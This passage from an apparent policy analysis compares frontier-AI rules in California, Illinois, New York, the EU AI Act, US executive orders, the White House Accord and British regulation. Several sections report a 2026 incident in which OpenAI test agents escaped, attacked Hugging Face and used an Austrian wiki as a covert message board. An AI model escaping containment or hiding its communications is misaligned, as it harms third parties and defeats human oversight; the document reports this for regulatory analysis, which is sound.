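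Liability was harder to solve. Suppose a company publishes a model that cost $300 million to train, and a criminal group spends $2 million fine-tuning it to attack power stations. The group has spent too little to count as a developer under the bill. If an attack succeeded, the attorney general could sue the company, and a court would consider whether the company had taken reasonable care before publishing the model and whether the model had materially helped the attack. The bill was also badly drafted on this point. Read literally, its definition of a fine-tuned "derivative" covered only copies whose fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which excluded cheap misuse like this. The company's duties for the original model would still have applied.

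Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, a blog post by a persistent critic, called the bill a kind of purgatory for open models. It argued that courts would have to define reasonable care without accepted safety standards, and that safeguards strong enough to survive fine-tuning might make a model worse. The uncertainty was real and might have led a cautious company to keep a harmless model closed. But if a model could help someone kill thousands of people, its developer could not correct the mistake after publication, so the bill was meant to encourage some caution about publishing.

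Small companies worried too, although the bill did not cover them. At the hearing, a representative of a San Diego firm that forecasts weather for farmers acknowledged that its model was exempt. But he feared that a larger model on which small firms had built their products might be shut down because someone else had misused it.

The critics also disputed the timing. Hyperdimensional argued that policy should respond to known facts and that Hinton's opinion was not enough. When a committee member asked what harm waiting would do, Wiener pointed to data privacy and social media, where legislators had acted only after the damage was done. His examples show that waiting can cause harm, but they are weaker evidence that a legislature can write good rules for a danger it has not yet seen.

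### Newsom's argument about size

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked with sensitive data or made critical decisions, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model.

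Supporters answered that the threshold only determined who had to test. Wiener had told the Senate committee that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, but its ability at any one task is harder to predict. Nobody could therefore know what a model larger than any existing one could do until someone tested it. California Compute added that no law can cover every future risk, and that legislators could have passed the bill and widened it later.

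Newsom was right that a model's size is an imperfect guide to its danger. A small model trained on biological data could be more useful to someone building a weapon than a large model that writes advertisements. But this is a reason to cover more models, which would have added to the burden on innovation that he also wanted to avoid. A law that leaves out some dangerous models can still reduce the risk from the ones it covers.

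The amendments had made the bill more vulnerable to his objection. Until June it had also covered models that matched the performance of a 10²⁶-operation model with less computing power. Industry groups complained that this definition was unclear and that size was a poor measure of risk. Wiener removed the performance test and added the $100 million minimum cost. If computing prices then halved, that amount would buy 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the bill would no longer cover models below that size. The state agency could change the number of operations from 2027, but not the minimum cost.

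Newsom's preference for looking at how people use a system works well for software that screens job applicants, where the harm depends on the use, but less well for a model that is dangerous before it has any users. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during a test inside OpenAI. A rule about deployment in high-risk settings might not have applied to that test, whereas SB 1047's duties began before training.

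Newsom later accepted a threshold based on size when he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, in September 2025. It defines a frontier model by the same 10²⁶ operations but imposed much lighter requirements on companies whose models exceed that threshold. This suggests that his 2024 objection to SB 1047 was as much about its requirements as about its use of size.

### What came back

California's SB 53 became the model for laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. All three laws use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its central duty, which comes from SB 1047's safety protocol, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risks (DLA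 Piper, 2026).

Later state legislation also revived SB 1047's requirement to report incidents. Illinois gives developers 72 hours, the same limit as in SB 1047, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026). SB 53 protects whistleblowers, as SB 1047 would have, and Illinois strengthened that protection by requiring confidential reporting channels inside companies, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

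Only Illinois brought back the annual outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. From January 2028, it applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Two other California bills deal with who would do such checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed private bodies that would certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

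The three laws do not require developers to be able to shut a model down or cloud companies to identify their customers. They also leave out the most demanding part of SB 1047, the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm and to hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it. Developers must now publish their own rules and follow them, but the state does not decide whether those rules are good enough.

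Anthropic had pointed out the weakness of this approach in its letter two years earlier. If the law requires only openness, a company can publish very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. The Illinois auditors can catch a company that breaks its promises, but they will find less to criticize in one that promises little. Anthropic had also suggested that more detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once good practice had become clearer. That time has arrived, and the states still let the companies decide what their frameworks contain.

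The later state laws also set much smaller fines than SB 1047 would have. Illinois caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on training compute could have been fined up to $100 million and $300 million, respectively. However, SB 53 allows a fine for a missed report even if nobody was hurt, which the final version of SB 1047 did not.

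Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for those states, so the laws may work as a national standard unless the federal government overrides them before the first Illinois audits.

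## The European Union's AI Act and general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, lets a regulator decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough and, in extreme cases, take a model off the market. California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, let developers decide what their safety frameworks contain. The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, whereas most regulators elsewhere had issued ethics guidelines and recommendations.

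The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, mostly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk systems, which include software for hiring, policing and the courts, must pass an assessment before sale, work under human oversight and come with extensive documentation, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) summarises. The third tier mainly requires disclosure, so a chatbot must identify itself as a machine and a deepfake must carry a label. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is minimal risk and faces almost no new duties.

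### How models entered a law about uses

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained only rules of this kind. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it fitted none of the tiers, and this gap became hard to ignore after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief, signed by Timnit Gebru among others, which argued that developers should not be able to disclaim responsibility and leave it to the companies that build on their models. In June the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of "foundation models", its name for large models with many uses. About 150 executives of European companies, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned in an open letter that the Parliament's text would make Europe less competitive.

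In November 2023, with negotiations between the Parliament and the governments nearly over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would at first face no penalty for breaking a code. The three governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made the same argument against SB 1047 the following year. France and Germany also had an interest in protecting Mistral, in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, which were Europe's main hopes of competing with the American laboratories. Both companies opposed the model rules, and one of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs.

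Smaller firms, by contrast, wanted binding duties on the developers of the models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents them, argued that if the law spared the models, the cost of compliance would fall on the companies that build products with them. Rights groups and safety groups, including the Future of Life Institute, also wanted binding duties. Rights groups wanted to know what was in the training data and safety groups wanted tests for dangerous abilities, both of which only the developer could provide.

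The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December, after three days of talks. The model rules stayed binding, with heavier duties for the most capable models. The three governments got codes of practice that companies could use to show compliance, lighter paperwork for most openly released models, and a high threshold for the heavier duties. GPT-4 probably exceeded that threshold, but few other models did. A year later, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still counted only a handful of companies with models subject to the heavier duties.

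### What every provider owes, and what the largest owe

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The documentation includes the training compute and the energy used. The 2023 "Stochastic Parrots" statement called for similar disclosure, with more of it made public.

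The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the European Union's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so belongs in this group, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the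 data set.

The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) additionally requires providers to evaluate such models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its computers against theft and attack.

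### Working out the training compute

A simple formula for estimating training compute is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (the words and pieces of words that the model reads). To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes about 2N operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as many, or 4N. That makes 6N for each token.

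Meta's model Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is almost four times the EU threshold, but well below the 2023 US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, checked the formula against a more detailed count for the same model. The detailed count gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

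The second method estimates compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed the chips actually achieved, usually between 20 and 60 percent. Meta used 16,384 chips, each able to do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If they ran at 40 percent of top speed, the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations took about 67 days. A regulator who knows these figures can check whether the two estimates agree.

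### Where the threshold goes wrong

The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate the largest training runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold set near the frontier soon covers many models that are no longer there. Erben and colleagues therefore advised raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, which would let the regulator concentrate on the ten to twenty most advanced models. But better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The right direction depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to pick out the newest and least understood models, it should rise with the frontier. If it is meant to pick out models with a dangerous level of ability, it should fall as that level takes less compute to reach, unless society has learned to cope with it in the meantime.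 The Act is closer to the first purpose, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission can change the number without a new law, but 10²⁵ was still in force in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

Newsom's objection that a small, specialised model can be dangerous also applies to the Act. ESM3, a model trained on proteins, took 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the Act's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway. The Act can therefore cover such models, which SB 1047 could not do after Wiener removed its performance test, but only if officials look for them.

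The EU's training-compute threshold also does not count the computing a model does after training, even though some newer models become more capable by working through a problem at length before answering. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to reach frontier ability while staying below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

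It is also unclear which computation counts as training. Developers often train a model partly on text generated by another model. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate this text, because the text can be reused for other models and is hard to trace. But the Act's preamble lists synthetic data among the things that count. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, partly on text that took another 4 × 10²⁴ to generate, would therefore exceed the threshold only under the preamble's rule.

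Finally, the companies report their own figures. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, so a developer whose true figure was 1.5 × 10²⁵ could report 0.8 × 10²⁵ without raising much suspicion. Cloud companies could supply independent figures, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues doubted that the EU could legally demand them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical means of checking reported compute under either the EU law or the American order.

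Erben and colleagues still defended the measure, because no other indicator is available as early and is as hard to game without making the model less capable. It is defensible as a first filter, since the Act lets providers contest the result and lets the Commission add models that the filter missed.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides the details. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and providers can choose whether to sign. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers. The third, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk.

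The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice requires a developer to write a framework with measurable levels of risk and a point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The developer then looks for ways a particular model could cause large-scale harm, tests the model, usually with outside evaluators, and compares the results with those levels. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and keeps monitoring the model after release. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health or rights.

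The duty to hold back an unacceptably risky model resembles the provision of SB 1047 that later American laws left out. But the developer still sets the risk levels. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code gives too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system, and *Bounding the Black Box* found no major legal framework that defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

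Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies initially signed the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, which had opposed the model rules two years earlier. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists no Chinese developer among the signatories.

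Refusing to sign the code of practice does not exempt a company from the Act. Meta must show in some other way that it meets the same duties. Its Llama 3.1 model is above the threshold, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signatories gain some legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

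### Fundamental rights and systemic risk

On paper, the Act overcomes the division between AI ethics and AI safety. Its definition of systemic risk covers harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Commission's list of large-scale harms includes threats to fundamental rights alongside biological weapons and loss of control.

In practice the model rules fit the safety side's concerns better. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of a model, so a provider could argue that a bias found in much weaker models does not count. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the Act's definition confusing. The Code requires signatories always to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is only among the further risks they must consider.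 Rights groups objected to this ranking while the Code was still a draft. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission's research centre, suggests a partial remedy. It proposes measuring how widely people use a model, since even a moderate bias can do great harm if the model makes or informs millions of decisions.

The ethics side's main gains are in the high-risk tier, whose rules the EU has postponed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments from July 2026, changed the timetable as follows:

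| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

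The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Someone rejected by biased hiring software must now wait until the end of 2027 for these protections, while the rules against catastrophic misuse already apply. Legislators did the opposite in the American examples that Swoboda and colleagues used against the distraction claim. But this is weak evidence for that claim, because industry's complaints about cost and the missing standards are a simpler explanation for the delay than fear of extinction. The new ban also addresses a harm that people already suffer.

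Neither camp is satisfied with the Act, and both want someone other than the companies to check the companies' claims. Ebers, cited in *Bounding the Black Box*, argues that the Act's risk categories are inflexible and that most providers of high-risk systems certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. Mittelstadt and Wachter, who had answered Hinton's warnings in 2023, wrote with Laux that the Act confuses an acceptable level of risk with trustworthiness. From the safety side, three advocacy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

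### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or have others test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine a provider for a misleading answer to a request for information. Before issuing an order, the Commission normally talks to the provider, which can offer commitments that become binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

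The attack on Hugging Face came three weeks before these powers began. The DIGITAL SME Alliance complained that Europe's response "has been silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not been in informal talks with the office.

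In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report but did not say when, although the law requires reports without undue delay. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

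On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed reports but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If she is right, a system that relies on providers' reports will miss some of the most important incidents even when the providers are honest.

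The companies may also argue that the Act does not apply, because the incidents happened during tests and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official has said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This position is awkward because the duty to prevent an escape would begin only after the escape. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, since it requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as its use. The research exemption also does not cover a model that was already on sale when the company tested it. A court may have to decide, and if the companies won, the Act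 would have the same gap as a rule that covers only deployment.

Staffing limits what the Commission can do in the meantime. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, called the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

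KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the Commission received the latest replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter said in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and it had not yet fined any provider under the model rules.

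## National policy in the United States and the United Kingdom

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a national law on frontier models like the EU's. The US government has relied on company promises and presidential orders, and the UK government on existing regulators. As of October 2026, Congress had passed no law broadly regulating AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), and it passed none in November. The closest federal statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, covers only intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes.

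### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted a list of commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased weights against theft. They also agreed to share information about risks, develop watermarks for synthetic media, and study bias and threats to privacy. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September.

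The list addressed concerns from both the ethics and the safety sides, but it set no minimum amount of testing and named no inspector. The pledges about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the existing frontier, a threshold as hard to measure as the pause letter's "more powerful than GPT-4".

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 turned part of these promises into a legal duty. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

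Companies had to report any model they trained or planned to train with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that applied until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise definition. They had to describe the training, how they protected the weights and the results of adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The protein model ESM3 would have exceeded it tenfold, so the order had already partly addressed Newsom's objection about small, specialised models.

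Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 of the chips Meta used for Llama 3.1. Such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed.

The order required companies to report their test results, but it set no standard that a model had to pass and did not require permission to release one.

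The order's provisions on discrimination and labour added few new duties for private companies. Biden told the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department to publish guidance on software that screens tenants. He also asked for reports on AI in criminal justice and on AI's effects on jobs, and for a set of good practices for employers. The guidance explained how existing civil rights laws applied. Those laws survived the order's repeal, so a rejected tenant could still sue, but no other federal law required reporting on frontier models.

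### What an order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president can use one to direct how agencies use the powers and money Congress has given them, what they buy, and which cases they pursue first. A president cannot use one to create a crime or tax, or to take over private property without legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it.

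Biden needed a statute to support the reporting duty and chose the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies about industries that matter to national defence. Critics objected that Congress had written the Act for weapons and steel, not for commercial software. The order's defenders said that the Act defines national defence broadly and that officials had long used it to survey industries. Both arguments had merit, and no court settled the question while the order was in force. But a duty to hold back a dangerous model, as in SB 1047, would have gone well beyond a request for information and would almost certainly have needed a new law.

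The other weakness was that the next president could cancel the order without Congress. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized it, and a final rule would have taken longer to withdraw.

The repeal mattered abroad because most leading developers are American. Foreign governments could no longer count on the US government to collect test results that it might share with them. They had also seen how quickly a new president could undo a policy made by executive order. A government that restricts its own companies in exchange for American restrictions needs those restrictions to outlast the president who agreed to them. A treaty would last longer, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which no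 recent president could have expected for an agreement on AI. Three weeks after the repeal, the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

Legislatures also change policy, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk systems. But the EU had to pass an amending law to do so, which gave other governments and companies months of warning.

### The Action Plan and the states

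Trump's replacement order of 23 January 2025 made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and required a plan to achieve it. The resulting Action Plan, published that July, contained more than 90 measures to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and promote American technology abroad.

The plan still addressed catastrophic risk. It called for research on controlling AI systems, government tests of frontier models for cyber and biological dangers, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. But it directed NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Federal policy after the change of government therefore kept more of the safety side's concerns than of the ethics side's.

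The administration also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directing agencies to consider withholding some grants from states with burdensome rules.

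Such an order cannot cancel a state law by itself. A federal court would have to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute or regulation. Because Congress has passed no general AI law, state laws have little to conflict with and are harder to overturn. The government must rely on broader arguments, for instance that a state is interfering with trade across its borders.

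That is one reason the White House asked Congress for a national framework in 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also have put existing federal programmes into law, protecting them from repeal by a later president (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

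### The White House Accord

In the meantime the administration went back to voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 order told officials to develop a voluntary framework with frontier developers, according to *AI After The Midterms* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Jones Walker. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House to end confusion about the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the rules private and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. Because the rules are private, outsiders cannot check whether companies have followed them.

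On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public agreement with four layers of control. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for putting these layers into effect, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What each company accepted | Date |
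|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
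| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company is responsible, and its dates make it possible to check whether a company has at least hired an auditor. But it includes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own, and the auditor reports to the company's board.

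Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no statute requires the controls or sets a penalty for a company that abandons them. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, might treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have trouble proving that a company's controls were not "robust". Trump did not include the commission among the agencies he said would deal with wrongdoing.

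Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as a start. The signatories wrote that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A trial period could help legislators learn which audits work. However, four of the six companies had already promised outside testing in July 2023, and Nvidia had done so that September. Three years later, the federal government again asked for much the same promise, after an attack by agents from one of the first four companies.

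Internal teams also have little effect if managers ignore them. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. A board committee might have heard those concerns, but the accord does not give employees the right to take them to a regulator, a right that SB 1047 would have provided.

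### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in technology. The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's under secretary for research. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, coordinates federal agencies, and must deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The force is not a regulator, so Clayton's post gives him no new power to inspect a model or stop its release.

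In November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate criminal and civil cases and prevent misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal groups and companies. It also takes over the work of the department's earlier AI task force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department also instructed it to advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

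### A new Congress with old limits

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Some of them were probably thinking of electricity bills rather than catastrophic risks from AI, so the poll result does not show how many want rules for frontier models.

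Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The administration has opposed binding safety rules. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore expects hearings and demands for documents before any major law. Congress could also attach a smaller measure to a bill it has to pass, such as the annual defence budget.

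The main proposal on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte wrote together. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The new version would also require more incident reports, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. A national minimum would suit Democrats, who want to keep the stricter state laws, but it would remove much of the benefit companies hoped to get from a federal law, which was a single set of rules.

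No law has passed yet, but Democratic committee leaders have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. From January they can subpoena testimony and documents, which is more than the accord allows anyone outside the companies to do. However, they cannot use a subpoena to make a developer build a safer model.

### Britain's existing regulators

The United Kingdom chose a different way to avoid a new law. In a white paper of March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, for example, and the financial regulator with AI in banks. The principles had no legal force of their own, but the government said it might later require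 regulators to take them into account.

The best argument for this approach is that a medical regulator can already recognize a dangerous device and has the power to act. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, needed no new AI law to warn Snap in October 2023 that the company might not have properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot, especially for children. Snap revised its assessment, and the office closed the case in May 2024.

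But the commissioner could intervene because the chatbot processed personal data. Suppose a laboratory in London were testing agents that broke out and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did. The commissioner could investigate if personal data leaked, and the police could look for a person who had broken the law against hacking. No regulator could have demanded the test plan beforehand or ordered the laboratory to improve its containment on the grounds that the model was dangerous. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only with the developers' agreement.

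In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised to close this gap with binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. In November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a law would turn existing voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent.

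The government then delayed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration, and in June that they were planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. Adding copyright made agreement harder, because artists and technology companies were already fighting over training data. By autumn 2026, more than two years after the manifesto, the government still had no frontier AI bill before Parliament.

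### Speed, China and lasting duties

Governments that avoid legislation can act quickly. Biden issued his order seven months after GPT-4 appeared, and the companies signed the White House Accord about eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The EU took more than five years to go from the Commission's first proposal to enforcing its rules on models. Officials can also change guidance when the technology changes. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the recommendations of an earlier House AI task force had already been "rendered obsolete".

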